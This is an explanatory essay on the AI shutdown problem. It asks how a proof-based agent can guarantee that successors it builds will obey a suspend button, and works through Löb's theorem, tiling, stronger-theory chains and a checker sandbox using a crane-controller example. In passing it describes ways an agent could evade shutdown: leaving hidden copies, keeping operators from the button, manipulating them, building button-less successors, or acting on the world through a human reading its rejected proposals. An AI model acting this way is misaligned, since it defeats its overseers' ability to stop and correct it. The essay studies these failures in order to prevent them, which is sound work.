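# Proving that successors will obey shutdown: tiling agents and Löb's theorem

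## The suspend button, successors and agents that act on proofs

The shutdown problem is the task of building an artificial agent that stops when its operators press a button, and that has no incentive either to prevent the press or to provoke it. This is easy for a simple machine, because an engineer can wire the button to the power supply. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) observes that it becomes difficult when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling its shutdown code, keeping people away from the button, manipulating them, or building new agents that have no button. The last option raises the question of how an agent could guarantee, before it builds other agents, that they will stop too. A "successor" is any agent that another agent builds, including a rewritten version of the builder.

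The question in its present form comes from two papers, both mainly the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, asked whether an agent that acts on mathematical proofs can approve building closely similar agents, with similar goals, which then approve further ones in the same way. Two years later, Soares and colleagues added the shutdown button. They call an agent "corrigible" if it tolerates or assists its programmers' corrections, and one of their conditions is that such an agent creates new agents only if those are also corrigible. Their requirements for a shutdown utility function include a narrower version of this condition, that the agent should build successors only insofar as these obey shutdown commands.

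Both papers study simplified models. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff present a toy formalism, and they do not claim that the limits Kurt Gödel found in formal theories will keep anyone from building AI. Soares and colleagues do not expect to use their methods to attach literal buttons to real agents. In a later retrospective, *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, a web supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI researchers compare such models to the textbook exercise of a perfect sphere rolling down a frictionless plane. Real AI systems do not come with goals that a programmer can freely set, and they need not consist of readable code. Researchers study the simplified problem in the hope that anyone who cannot solve it will do no better with a real system.

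### A crane whose controller writes controllers

Suppose that a program, controller A, runs a crane in a container yard. At each tick of the clock, A reads the sensors and the suspend button, sends a command to the motors, and may also write a new program onto any computer in the yard. It might do so because a second crane needs a controller, or because it has found a faster way to plan its lifts. The yard's one firm rule is that everything must stop within two ticks of a button press.

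If the rule only requires A to stop, a controller that A built can keep running. Suppose A wrote controller B last week to run the second crane, and B never reads the button. When someone presses it, A halts at once, but the second crane keeps swinging its load. B might even be a standby copy of A that takes over when A stops responding. That is a sensible safeguard against crashes, but it defeats the purpose of the button. LessWrong, a discussion site with a reference wiki on these topics, addresses this in its statement of the shutdown problem, which says the agent should suspend itself to disk without leaving a hidden copy in the environment to carry on with the old goal.

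So the rule has to cover a family of programs. A belongs to the family from tick 0. Any other program joins at the tick when a member writes or alters it, and no program ever leaves. The suspend property, S, is that if someone presses the button at tick p, no member of the family is running at tick p+2 or later. "Running" means sending motor commands or writing programs. A stopped crane has its brakes locked and its load hanging.

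S stipulates how the agent should shut down, and a real yard might regret that choice. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that drops control of heavy machinery the instant it receives the signal may endanger people nearby, while one that first dismantles what it has begun must keep parts of itself active for hours or days. S is also satisfied by a crane that never moves, or by a controller that locks the button away where nobody can press it. S covers only what happens after a press, whereas keeping the button within reach depends on the agent's incentives.

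### Claims that a single bad tick refutes

The two-tick deadline makes S a safety property, which in computer science means a claim that some bad thing never happens. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) uses the classic definition by Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider, under which the bad thing, if it happens, happens at an identifiable point and nothing afterwards can undo it. For S, the bad thing is a family member running two or more ticks after a press, and a log of the yard up to that tick proves the violation.

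Without a deadline, the rule becomes "after a press, the family eventually stops". No log can refute this, because a crane that is still swinging a thousand ticks after the press may stop at the next tick. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) classifies such claims by whether a finite record can confirm or refute them. A finite record can refute "f never occurs" and can confirm "eventually s is reached", but it can do neither for "s occurs infinitely often".

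Logicians make a related distinction by counting quantifiers. A mechanical check is a procedure that always finishes and answers yes or no. A Σ1 statement has the form "some number passes the check", and a Π1 statement has the form "every number passes the check". One example proves a Σ1 statement. One counterexample refutes a Π1 statement, but no finite list of passed checks proves it. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, is Π1, because a computer can check any given even number by trying all the pairs. "Whenever the press comes, the family eventually stops" means that for every possible press time n there is a tick t by which everything has stopped. Such "for every n there is a t" statements are called Π2. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that, for programs in general, "never performs the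 forbidden operation" is exactly Π1 and "eventually answers every request" is exactly Π2, and that no rewording can make the second property Π1.

S is a Π1 statement, provided that the yard is known, deterministic and computable. Let c₀ be the complete state of the yard at tick 0, down to the contents of every computer's memory, and let F be the rule that takes the state at one tick, together with the fact of whether anyone is pressing the button, to the state at the next. Now choose a number of ticks s and a press record x, a string of s zeros and ones that marks the ticks at which someone presses. The check runs as follows:

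1. Start from c₀ and apply F s times, reading the presses from x.
2. After each tick, add to the family list every program that a member has just written or altered.
3. If x contains a press at some tick p, look for a family member that is running at any tick from p+2 up to s.

The procedure ends after s rounds. Write Viol(x, s) if it finds such a member. S is then the statement

∀x ∀s ¬Viol(x, s)

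or in words, no press record and no length of time produce a violation. Kang and Kim give the safety of any program this same form. The two quantifiers count as one, because a single number can encode both x and s.

The argument uses each of the three conditions on the yard. If F is not computable, step 1 may never finish. Determinism ensures that one press record yields one history. The argument can still allow for chance events if the record x also lists the results of coin tosses and S demands good behaviour for every possible result. Requiring the family to stop with probability 99.9 percent is a different and weaker demand. The condition most likely to fail in practice is that the yard is known. If the model leaves out a computer in the site office, the family can spread there without ever appearing on the list. A proof about the model carries over to the real yard only if the real yard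 can do nothing that the model cannot. Kang and Kim stress that this is a factual claim about the world, which no proof inside the model can establish.

### What a proof is, and how a finite one covers every tick

Testing A on ten thousand press records doesn't show what it does on the others, but a proof can cover them all. A formal theory consists of axioms, sentences taken as starting points, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. A proof is a finite list of sentences in which each is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. "T proves φ", written T ⊢ φ, means that T has a proof whose last line is φ. Checking a proposed proof is mechanical, while searching for one may take any amount of time or never succeed. "T proves φ" is therefore a Σ1 statement, and the proof is the example that establishes it. It is also a different statement from φ itself, since φ may be about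 whether the crane stops, while "T proves φ" is about whether a certain list of sentences exists.

The base theory T must be at least as strong as basic arithmetic. Basic arithmetic is enough for the crane because numbers can encode programs, states of the yard and proofs, so S can be written as a sentence about numbers.

The usual way to prove a claim about infinitely many ticks is to find an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, that every tick preserves, and that rules out a violation. Proving these three properties covers press records of every length. Suppose for now that A cannot write programs. At the start of each tick, its code checks whether anyone pressed the button during the previous tick and, if so, sets a flag in memory. While the flag is set, A keeps the brakes locked and sends nothing, and no line of the code clears the flag. The invariant is "if anyone pressed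 at an earlier tick, the flag is set by the end of this one". It holds at tick 0 because there are no earlier ticks. Each further tick preserves it, because either the press came during the previous tick and A now sets the flag, or it came earlier and the flag is already set. It rules out a violation because after a press at tick p, the flag is set by the end of p+1 and A is idle at p+2.

If A can write programs again, the second argument fails, because it must also cover the tick at which A installs B and everything B does afterwards.

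In an example adapted from Pérez-Acle, a version of B runs the crane impeccably and spends its idle time testing even numbers above 2 against Goldbach's conjecture. If it ever finds one that is not the sum of two primes, it starts to ignore the button. This B has property S if and only if the conjecture is true, so a proof that it obeys would settle a problem that was still open in November 2026. Pérez-Acle shows more generally that any set of mechanically checkable rules that never certifies an unsafe program must fail to certify some safe ones. It is less clear how much this matters to an engineer. In Pérez-Acle's simulations on 2.2 million random programs, such cases were rare, and only programs built for the purpose produced them reliably. Kang and Kim add that the theorem rules out a single procedure that sorts all programs into safe and unsafe, but does not rule out a proof for any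 particular safe program. They advise designing a system with its proof in mind instead of building it first and looking for a proof later.

### Agents that wait for a proof

A proof-based agent applies this standard to its own actions. Before it acts, it searches T for a proof of a required statement about the action, called the agent's criterion of action. For A, the criterion can be "if A takes this action now, S holds". A checks each candidate action and picks among those for which it finds a proof, perhaps by how many containers they move. If it finds no proof for any of them, it does nothing, and the result is the null outcome, written ∅.

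The proof for a motor command is short because it follows almost entirely from the invariant above. The proof for "Install B", however, must cover every command that B will ever send and every program that B will ever write. A would reject the Goldbach version of B even though it may well be harmless, which is a drawback of relying on proof. The null outcome, in which A does nothing, keeps A's own crane still but does not stop a bad B that A installed the day before, so A must take all its precautions before installing B.

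B may want successors of its own, and those may want theirs, so researchers are interested in properties that "tile", as a pattern repeats across a tiled floor. A property tiles if agents that have it approve successors that also have it, without limit. A guarantee that lapses in the fourth generation of controllers is of little use to a yard that replaces its software every month.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, state the definition in terms of a trustor and a trustee. The trustor trusts the trustee if, given the chance to modify it, the trustor does not prefer to. Such a claim always refers to a particular set of possible modifications. Demski and colleagues, who work with agents that weigh probabilities, also warn that a desirable property will not generally tile on its own, because whatever else the argument relies on has to tile too. For the crane, this means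 that if A's case for B rests on B's habit of proving things before it installs new code, B must pass on that habit as well as its obedience to the button. Otherwise the case for B's own successors fails. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that tiling theorems are still far from giving significant practical advice.

A could be sure of B by working out in advance everything B will do and checking it. But B would then add little beyond speed, and A would hardly need it to get better plans. Demski and colleagues credit Yudkowsky and Herreshoff with the Vingean principle that a tiling result should allow for a trustor that cannot predict what the trustee will do. This rules out checking every action in advance, so A has to argue from general facts about B. The most natural such fact is that B, like A, acts only after proving that the action is safe.

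A would like to conclude that B's actions will be safe because B will have proved them safe. LessWrong's *tiling agents* entry describes trust between logical agents in these terms, as a formal proof that whatever later agents conclude will be true. But Löb's theorem, a 1955 result about what a theory can prove about its own proofs, blocks this inference when A and B reason in the same theory.

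## A successor that proves each action safe in its parent's own theory

Suppose that controller A has finished writing controller B and must decide whether to install it. B is a proof-based agent too, with the same theory T and the same criterion of action. To keep the logic short, let B make a single decision, which may be a motor command or the installation of a further program. Write Safe(b) for the statement "if B takes action b, then S holds", and □φ for "T proves φ", which is itself a sentence about numbers. A can then argue as follows:

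1. Suppose that B takes some action b.
2. B's code passes nothing to the motors or the installer until a proof checker has accepted a proof of Safe(b) in T. So □Safe(b).
3. Therefore Safe(b).
4. B takes b, and if B takes b then S holds. So S holds.

If B finds no proof and does nothing, its crane stays braked, and A can prove S for that case directly.

A can prove step 2 in T by reading the code, because checking a proof is mechanical. Step 4 is plain logic. But step 3 infers that a statement is true because T proves it. Without that step, A can still show that if B violates S, then T proves a false sentence. This is enough to assure anyone who believes T proves only truths that B will obey S. But A acts only on what it can prove in T, so it needs a proof in T that T's conclusions about B's actions are true.

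### Why A does not check B's actions one by one

The argument above does not refer to any particular action, consistent with the Vingean principle that a parent need not predict what its successor will do. The principle is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who argued that nobody can predict in detail what a mind smarter than their own will do. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares explain, in an abstract reprinted in MIRI's *New report* (2015), that an agent that could predict its smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor.

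The LessWrong entry *Vingean reflection* illustrates the principle with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers did not predict its moves, but they had good reason to believe it would play to win because of how it searched through possible continuations. In a formal model, the principle becomes a rule that the parent may mention the successor's actions only inside quantifiers. A may prove "for every action b, if B takes b then T proves Safe(b)", but it may not rely on a list of the lifts that B will make on Tuesday.

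Such a list would be hard to make anyway. B's possible actions include installing any program it can write, so A would have to judge programs that nobody has thought of yet.

If A tested B instead of proving it safe, the risk of error would accumulate over the generations. If each replacement carried an independent 0.1 percent chance of a controller that ignores the button, a line of a thousand replacements would have only about a 37 percent chance of containing no such controller. Yudkowsky gives this accumulation of risk as the reason for studying proofs in his announcement of the 2013 paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. If the axioms are true, a proof adds no separate chance of failure at each step. He also points out that code is rewritten inside a computer chip, which is far more predictable than a container yard.

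### Löb's theorem, line by line

The soundness schema would justify step 3. It consists of the statements □φ → φ, or "if T proves φ, then φ", for every φ. If φ contains a variable n, the schema covers every value of n. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, points out that consistency is in effect a special case. When φ is "0 = 1", the schema gives □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. Since T refutes 0 = 1, this amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which is Con(T). Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent T does not prove Con(T), so A cannot have the whole schema.

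A needs only a few instances of the schema, those about cranes and buttons. Limiting the schema to these doesn't help, because Martin Löb's theorem applies to each φ separately: if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The proof uses three facts about provability, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists under their names in modal logic:

- **Necessitation.** If T proves φ, then T proves □φ. A proof is a finite object, and T is strong enough to confirm that it passes the check.
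- **Axiom K.** T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Given a proof of "φ implies ψ" and a proof of φ, one can join them and add a last line, ψ.
- **Axiom 4.** T proves □φ → □□φ. This is the reasoning behind necessitation, carried out within T.

It also needs a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel's method of coding sentences as numbers yields, for any φ, a sentence L such that T proves L ↔ (□L → φ). In words, L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves each of these lines:

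1. L → (□L → φ), from the construction of L.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)), by necessitation from line 1.
3. □L → □(□L → φ), by axiom K from line 2.
4. □L → (□□L → □φ), by axiom K again.
5. □L → □□L, by axiom 4.
6. □L → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □φ → φ, the assumption.
8. □L → φ, from lines 6 and 7.
9. L, because line 8 is what L is equivalent to.
10. □L, by necessitation from line 9.
11. φ, from lines 8 and 10.

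Lines 1 to 6 hold for any φ. The proof first uses the assumption at line 7, and four lines later T has proved φ, whatever φ is.

The trick resembles the logician Haskell Curry's paradox about sentences such as "if this sentence is true, then cranes can fly". Suppose the sentence is true. Then what it states holds, and its condition is met, so cranes can fly. This shows that if the sentence is true, cranes can fly, which is what the sentence states. So it is true, and cranes can fly. Arithmetic normally avoids the paradox because L is about proof instead of truth, so the reasoning reaches only □φ at line 6, where the paradox reaches φ. An instance of soundness supplies the missing step from □φ to φ, which completes the paradoxical argument.

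The difficulty also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once their language allows sentences like L. Most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy build on one of these logics. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the inconsistency.

### Trusting only statements about the button

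For the crane, let φ be Safe(b), where b is "lower the hook". Step 3 of A's argument requires T to prove □Safe(b) → Safe(b). By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it also proves Safe(b), in which case A could have shown that lowering the hook is safe without knowing anything about B's proofs. The same holds for every other b. The Löbian obstacle is that A can therefore trust B's proof that an action is safe only if A could prove this itself, and under the Vingean principle A should not count on being able to do so.

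So it does not help to demand less trust. A might ask for soundness only for statements of the form "action b implies S", and leave aside everything T proves about prime numbers or the weather. But the proof above uses soundness for one sentence only, the φ in question, so it works just as well on a short list of sentences as on all of them. (When the parent's theory is stronger than the successor's, a narrow list does lower the price of trust.)

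A's designers also can't fix this by adding the missing statements as axioms. Suppose they enlarge T to a theory T′ with the axiom "if T′ proves Safe(b), then Safe(b)" for every b, and let both controllers use T′. The eleven-line argument then works in T′ for every action. T′ proves that lowering the hook is safe, but it also proves that installing a controller that never reads the button is safe, so the controllers would approve both.

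Weaver describes the same obstacle with a more everyday example. A machine is allowed to take an action once it has verified a certain sentence, and it builds an assistant to search for proofs in the same theory. The assistant reports that it has proved the sentence. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly, but it learns from the report only that a proof exists, so it still cannot act. It has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, even though it knows the check will succeed. That would be tolerable in a yard where B only proposes lifts and A checks each proposal, but it does not help when B replaces A, or when B runs a crane at the far end of the yard and has to act within a tick.

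Weaver's machine may be unable to act even on its own results. It might find a short proof that a proof of the sentence exists, while the proof itself is astronomically long. The machine will then have shown that it could verify the sentence given enough time, but its rules will still not allow it to act.

Quantifiers raise a further difficulty. Suppose A numbers B's possible actions and proves in T that for every n, T proves action n safe. It does not follow that T proves every action safe. Weaver shows by example that no consistent theory of the relevant kind always allows this step. Let C(g) be the statement "g is not the code number of a proof of 0 = 1 in T", and reason within T about an arbitrary g. If g is not the code of such a proof, a finite check confirms this, so T proves C(g). If g is the code of such a proof, then T is inconsistent and proves everything, including C(g). Hence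 T proves "for every g, T proves C(g)". But "for every g, C(g)" is Con(T), which a consistent T does not prove.

An engineer may object that nobody verifies software using step 3. Real verification checks particular loops and variables, and B could be required to choose designs that are easy to check and to attach a proof to each change it makes. These are good requirements for B's own code, which A can read. But concluding that a policy of attaching proofs will keep the crane safe requires step 3 again. The engineer accepts that conclusion because he or she believes T is sound, which A cannot prove in T. The objection is strongest for successors that A understands. It is weaker for the thousandth controller in the line, which may rest on design principles A has never encountered, so that A can only argue from how the controller came about. The obstacle applies only when A's argument for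 safety relies on trusting B's proofs. A doesn't need to trust them if it can prove on other grounds, such as the wiring of the brakes, that every possible action of B leaves S intact.

### Criteria that approve every action

If T cannot supply step 3, perhaps the agents could use a criterion for action that does not need it. Designers can easily fix Weaver's two machines this way by letting them act on a proof of □φ wherever they may act on a proof of φ. The machine with the assistant can then act on the assistant's report, and the machine whose proof of φ is astronomically long can act on the short proof of □φ.

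This does not let A install B. If A may act on a proof of □Safe(b), then so may B, which has the same criterion. When B acts, A can then conclude only □□Safe(b), meaning that T proves that T proves the action safe. This is one layer more than A's criterion allows. Allowing two layers, or twenty, does not help, because B could then act on proofs with that many layers and A's conclusion would still have one more.

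The next idea is to allow any number of layers, so that an agent may act if, for some number k, Safe(b) with k layers of "T proves that" in front of it is true. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that this criterion also fails. When B acts, A learns that T proves "there is some such k". To meet the criterion itself, A would have to conclude from this that such a k exists, which requires T to be sound.

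Weaver describes a smaller case of the same problem. A machine might prove "Safe(b), or T proves Safe(b)" without being able to prove either half, though either half alone ought to permit the action. Ignoring every "T proves" in a sentence does not work either, because deleting those words makes some true sentences about provability false.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also tried a criterion that refers to itself, and its failure is the most instructive. Define ψ(b) so that

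ψ(b) ↔ Safe(b) ∨ □ψ(b)

In words, b meets the criterion if b is safe or if T proves that b meets the criterion. An agent takes b once it has proved ψ(b). This seems to allow any number of layers: b is safe, or T proves that b is safe, or T proves that T proves it, and so on. It also repairs the parent's inference. If B acts, then T proves ψ(b), so the second half of the definition is true, and therefore ψ(b) is true. A doesn't have to assume that T is sound, because □ψ(b) → ψ(b) follows from the definition for every b.

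But that is the assumption of Löb's theorem, so T proves ψ(b) for every action b, including installing a controller that ignores the button. ψ(b) can be true merely because T proves it, so the definition doesn't require the chain of "T proves that" to end in a safe action. Sentences equivalent to their own provability are called Henkin sentences, after the logician Leon Henkin, who asked whether they are provable. Löb found his theorem while answering that question.

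The result extends to any criterion ψ for which T proves, for every action b, that if T proves ψ(b), then ψ(b) holds. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that every action meets ψ. So a parent and successor that share a theory cannot use this inference to pass on a criterion that rules out some actions.

### Parents with stronger theories

Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove about its own proofs, but a stronger theory can prove that a weaker one is sound. Let T+1 be T plus the soundness schema for T. If A reasons in T+1 and B in T, step 3 of A's argument is an axiom of T+1, so A can install B.

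B reasons in T, so it cannot approve a successor that also reasons in T. The remedy is to give the founder a stronger theory. Let T+2 consist of T+1 together with the soundness schema for T+1. A founder with T+2 can install a successor with T+1, which can install one with T. The founder doesn't need to know anything about the last controller, because the founder's successor will have proved in T+1 that installing that controller implies S, and the founder's axioms include "if T+1 proves this, it is true".

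In the same way, T+n covers n generations after the founder. A yard that replaces its software every month could run for a year on T+12. This limits the length of a line of descent but not the number of controllers, since a controller with T+5 can install any number of controllers with T+4.

The theory T+ω contains the axioms of every T+n. For each n, it includes the soundness schema for T+n, because that schema is part of T+(n+1). A founder with T+ω can therefore choose how long its line will be by giving its successor T+12, say, or T+1,000,000. But it has to choose some finite n, because Löb's theorem rules out a successor that uses T+ω itself, and n then decreases with each successor. Adding the soundness schema for T+ω gives T+ω+1, and further theories can be built the same way. Their labels are ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. Each successor needs a smaller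 ordinal than its parent, and every strictly decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite, so the line ends wherever the founder starts.

An engineer could start at T+n with n equal to 10¹⁰⁰. The axioms have a short mechanical description, and at a billion replacements a second the line would last about 10⁹¹ seconds. This may be good enough for a container yard, but it is still not tiling, and some odd restrictions remain. For example, A cannot approve an exact copy of itself as a standby and has to install a copy with a weaker theory. A also cannot treat its own future as a special case. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies agents that regard later versions of themselves as an ordinary part of the environment. These agents also face problems of self-reference.

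Yudkowsky and Herreshoff show that one way of having each theory prove the next one sound, without any of them getting weaker, leads to inconsistency. It uses theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, where each Tₙ consists of T together with the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. The theories differ only in their numbering, so raising every index by one turns a proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁, and T₀ can verify this. T₀ therefore proves that whatever it proves about ordinary arithmetic, T₁ proves too. Since T₀ also has the soundness of T₁ among its axioms, it proves its own soundness for these sentences, including 0 = 1, even though no theory has its own soundness as an axiom. By Löb's theorem, T₀ is inconsistent. Later designs avoid both this inconsistency and the weakening from one theory to the next, but they have other drawbacks. The forum post *Vingean Reflection* treats the obstacle as solved while listing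 what remains unsatisfactory about these designs.

### What the descendants can no longer prove

Each step down the chain also leaves the successor able to prove less mathematics. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's example is a theorem about sequences that Reuben Goodstein studied in the 1940s. Each sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. Replacing every 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the second term. That term is then written in terms of 3, and replacing every 3 with a 4 and subtracting 1 gives the third term, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and keeps growing for an enormous time. Goodstein's theorem states that every such sequence still reaches 0 eventually.

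Let T be Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. For any particular starting number, PA proves that the sequence reaches 0. PA does not prove that the sequence reaches 0 for every starting number, but PA+1 does.

The usual proof replaces the base in each term with ω, which turns the numbers into ordinals below a limit called ε₀. These ordinals get smaller at every step, so the sequence must end. *Goodstein revisited* (2014) makes the connection precise for primitive recursive sequences, a broad class of computable ones, and lets the base grow by more than 1 at a time. It shows that, over PA, all such Goodstein sequences end if and only if no primitive recursive sequence of ordinals below ε₀ descends forever.

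Gerhard Gentzen showed that PA can justify induction up to each fixed ordinal below ε₀, and *A mathematical commitment without computational strength* (2020) notes that one can carry out his argument within PA. PA can therefore prove "for every starting number, PA proves that the sequence ends". Like the agent in Weaver's quantifier example, it has a proof that every case is provable but no proof that every case is true. PA+1 can get from the first to the second using its soundness schema.

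*A Uniform Characterization of Σ1-Reflection over the Fragments of Peano Arithmetic* (Freund, 2015) describes the exchange more exactly. It studies versions of PA with restricted induction. For all but the weakest of them, the soundness of a theory's Σ1 theorems is equivalent to the claim that a particular, extremely fast-growing function always returns a value. A successor that gives up such a soundness principle also gives up a proof that certain computations finish.

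In the yard, a founder using PA+1 could prove that a planning routine always produces a plan, even if the routine halts only because Goodstein sequences terminate, but its successor using PA could not. Losing this proof does not endanger S, since a planner that never finishes sends no commands. But a successor can also lose proofs of S. For example, a controller might obey the button unless it finds a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. The founder can prove that this controller always obeys, because PA+1 proves Con(PA). The successor cannot prove this in PA, so it has to reject the controller.

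Controllers of that kind are contrived, and the loss looks smaller if T is strong to begin with. If T is the usual axioms of set theory, even the last controller in the line could use nearly all of ordinary mathematics, including Goodstein's theorem, though the countdown would remain. How much stronger a parent's theory has to be also depends on what the parent wants to trust. For a Π1 statement such as S, the parent's theory can add much less than the full soundness schema.

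## Whether a shutdown property is easier to pass on than a whole goal

A can guarantee that its successors will stop on command more easily than it can guarantee that they will do everything else it was built to do. This is because of the logical form of S and because an idle crane complies with S. It has little to do with stopping being a small part of a crane controller's job.

### Doing nothing or reaching the goal

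The agents that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff study have a goal G, which an outcome either meets or fails to meet. For a crane, G might be "every container is aboard its ship by six o'clock". A parent that builds a successor for this goal can't prove that the successor will reach it, because the successor acts only on proofs and may not find any. The containers would then stay where they are. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore include the null outcome in the criterion of action. An agent takes action b only after proving

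b → (∅ ∨ G)

or in words, if it takes b, then either nothing of importance happens or the goal is reached. The parent has to establish two facts about the successor: that it has proved this statement for any action it takes, and that the result is ∅ if it takes none. If the parent can also trust the successor's proofs, both cases lead to "∅ or G", and the parent can build the successor.

This is a weak guarantee for a delivery goal, because the successor will either load the ship or leave the yard as it was, and the shipping company can't know in advance which.

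The promise is much better with S in place of G. A controller that does nothing sends no commands and writes no programs, so ∅ implies S as long as the rest of the family obeys the button. "∅ or S" is then equivalent to S, which is why A's criterion could be "if A takes this action now, S holds".

A crane holding a load can be an exception. Under S, a crane with locked brakes and a hanging load counts as stopped. Suppose the yard's safety officer objects to twenty tonnes hanging over a walkway and now requires every load to be on the ground within sixty ticks of a press. A controller with a container in the air at the time of the press then breaks the rule by doing nothing. The ∅ term has to stay, and the parent can prove only that its successor will either set the load down or leave it hanging.

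The designers can remove the term again by changing the default. They write a short routine that lowers the load and locks the brakes, prove by hand that it works from every position the crane can reach, and have it run whenever the controller finds no proof, so "doing nothing" now means lowering the load. This works only for machines that have a safe default in every state. An aircraft over the ocean doesn't, because it can't land safely within sixty ticks.

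### A trusted checker and an untrusted suggester

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe a sandbox that uses a criterion of this kind. One component, the suggester, may be a powerful search program that nobody understands. It proposes actions, each with a supposed proof that the action does not lead to some disaster D. A proof checker that people have examined and trust lets a proposal through only if the proof is valid. If it rejects every proposal, nothing happens, which is not a disaster. In the yard, D would be a violation of S, meaning that a family member runs at tick p+2 or later after a press at tick p.

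Even if the suggester were searching for ways to cause D, the only harm it could do through the checker would be of kinds that D doesn't cover. Engineers could replace the suggester every week without proving anything about it. They would need only to examine the checker, the axioms of T and the model of the yard, and to make sure that the suggester can affect the yard only through the checker. If a technician can read the rejected proposals on a screen, for example, the suggester can affect the yard through the technician, which no proof covers.

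The sandbox does not remove the Löbian obstacle. Suppose the suggester proposes a faster checker, or a second crane with its own checker. The old checker needs a proof that everything the new one approves will avoid D. If both use T, this repeats step 3 of A's argument, and Löb's theorem blocks that step for statements about D as it does for any others. The problem doesn't arise if only the suggester changes.

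### Barnacles

A successor may demand more of its actions than its parent does. Suppose B acts only after proving "if B takes b, then S holds and no container stands in the sun for more than an hour". Any proof of this yields a proof that S holds, so the extra aim doesn't weaken A's guarantee. B's successor can keep both aims and add a third. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call such additions barnacles. They want to avoid them because the repeating pattern they have in mind includes "similarity of the offspring's goals" (abstract, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*).

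Far more than this can change without affecting S. Among the actions it has proved safe, A chooses the one that moves the most containers. This preference is not part of A's criterion, and A's proof of S doesn't depend on it, so B may instead choose the action that uses the least electricity, and B's successor the one that produces the tallest stack. After ten replacements, the yard's controllers could still obey the button perfectly but no longer load any ships.

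A shutdown guarantee that survives drift in the other goals is useful exactly when those goals have drifted, because operators can then stop the controller and install one they wrote themselves. But S covers only what happens after the button is pressed. If the ranking favours tall stacks, it will probably also favour plans in which nobody presses the button, and S permits all of these. The aims that A leaves unprotected may include the ones that kept the button within the operators' reach.

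A narrow guarantee does have one technical advantage, because A needs to trust T only on statements of the form "if B takes b, then S holds". A does not need to trust B's proofs about its extra aim, which may be a much more complicated statement than S, such as "every request eventually gets an answer".

### Why consistency is enough

Löb's theorem rules out even this much trust if A reasons in T. The remedy so far has been to let A reason in T+1, which is T plus its soundness schema. For statements about the button, A can instead add the single sentence Con(T) to T.

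The reason is that Safe(b) is a Π1 statement, like S itself. It is false only if some press record and some number of ticks produce a log that shows both B taking b and a family member running too late. A mechanical check can look for this. The following argument then applies to Safe(b) and to every other Π1 statement φ:

1. Suppose that T proves φ, which states that every number passes a certain check.
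2. Suppose also that φ is false. Then some number k fails the check.
3. Checking k is a finite computation, and T is strong enough to reproduce it line by line. So T proves that k fails.
4. T proves φ, so T also proves that k passes.
5. T therefore proves a contradiction, and Con(T) is false.

If T is consistent, all its Π1 theorems are true. The converse also holds, because "0 = 1" counts as a Π1 statement whose check fails for every number. Anyone who trusts T on Π1 statements must therefore accept that T does not prove 0 = 1.

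In the yard, suppose that B lowers the hook after finding a proof in T that this is safe, and that S then fails. A log, perhaps 4,000 ticks long, now records the hook going down and a controller still running two ticks after a press. Checking this log gives a proof in T that lowering the hook was not safe. B already found a proof in T that it was safe, and a consistent theory can't prove both. An agent that reasons in T + Con(T) can make this argument for an arbitrary action b, without knowing which one B will take, and can then install B.

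Logicians have long known this equivalence, and proving it takes very little mathematics. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, state that it is provable in elementary arithmetic (EA), a fragment of Peano arithmetic with addition, multiplication and powers, but with induction only for simple statements. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) places the proof in a still weaker theory, for statements whose check runs quickly. It covers both the version for single sentences and the version with variables, which A needs because it argues about an arbitrary b. Both works are about arithmetic and don't mention shutdown buttons. Applying them to S is an inference from the fact that S is Π1.

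A can hardly avoid assuming Con(T). Suppose A's list of trusted statements includes one that T refutes, such as "a yard whose controller never stops moving satisfies S". If A trusts T on this statement, A accepts that the statement is true if T proves it. Since the statement is false, T must not prove it. An inconsistent T would prove every statement, including this one, so A has in effect accepted Con(T).

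### What the deadline saves

The argument fails for the rule without a deadline, "after a press, the family eventually stops". If this rule is false, some controller runs forever after some press, but no finite log is enough to establish this. T could therefore be consistent and still prove the false rule.

A consistent theory can wrongly prove that a controller will eventually stop. If Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it doesn't prove its own consistency, so adding the false axiom "PA proves 0 = 1" gives a theory that is still consistent. Suppose a controller responds to a press by searching for a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, and stops only when it finds one. The new theory proves that this controller eventually stops, but the controller never does. Because the theory is consistent, however, all its Π1 theorems are true, so if it proves that a controller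 is never running two or more ticks after a press, that is true.

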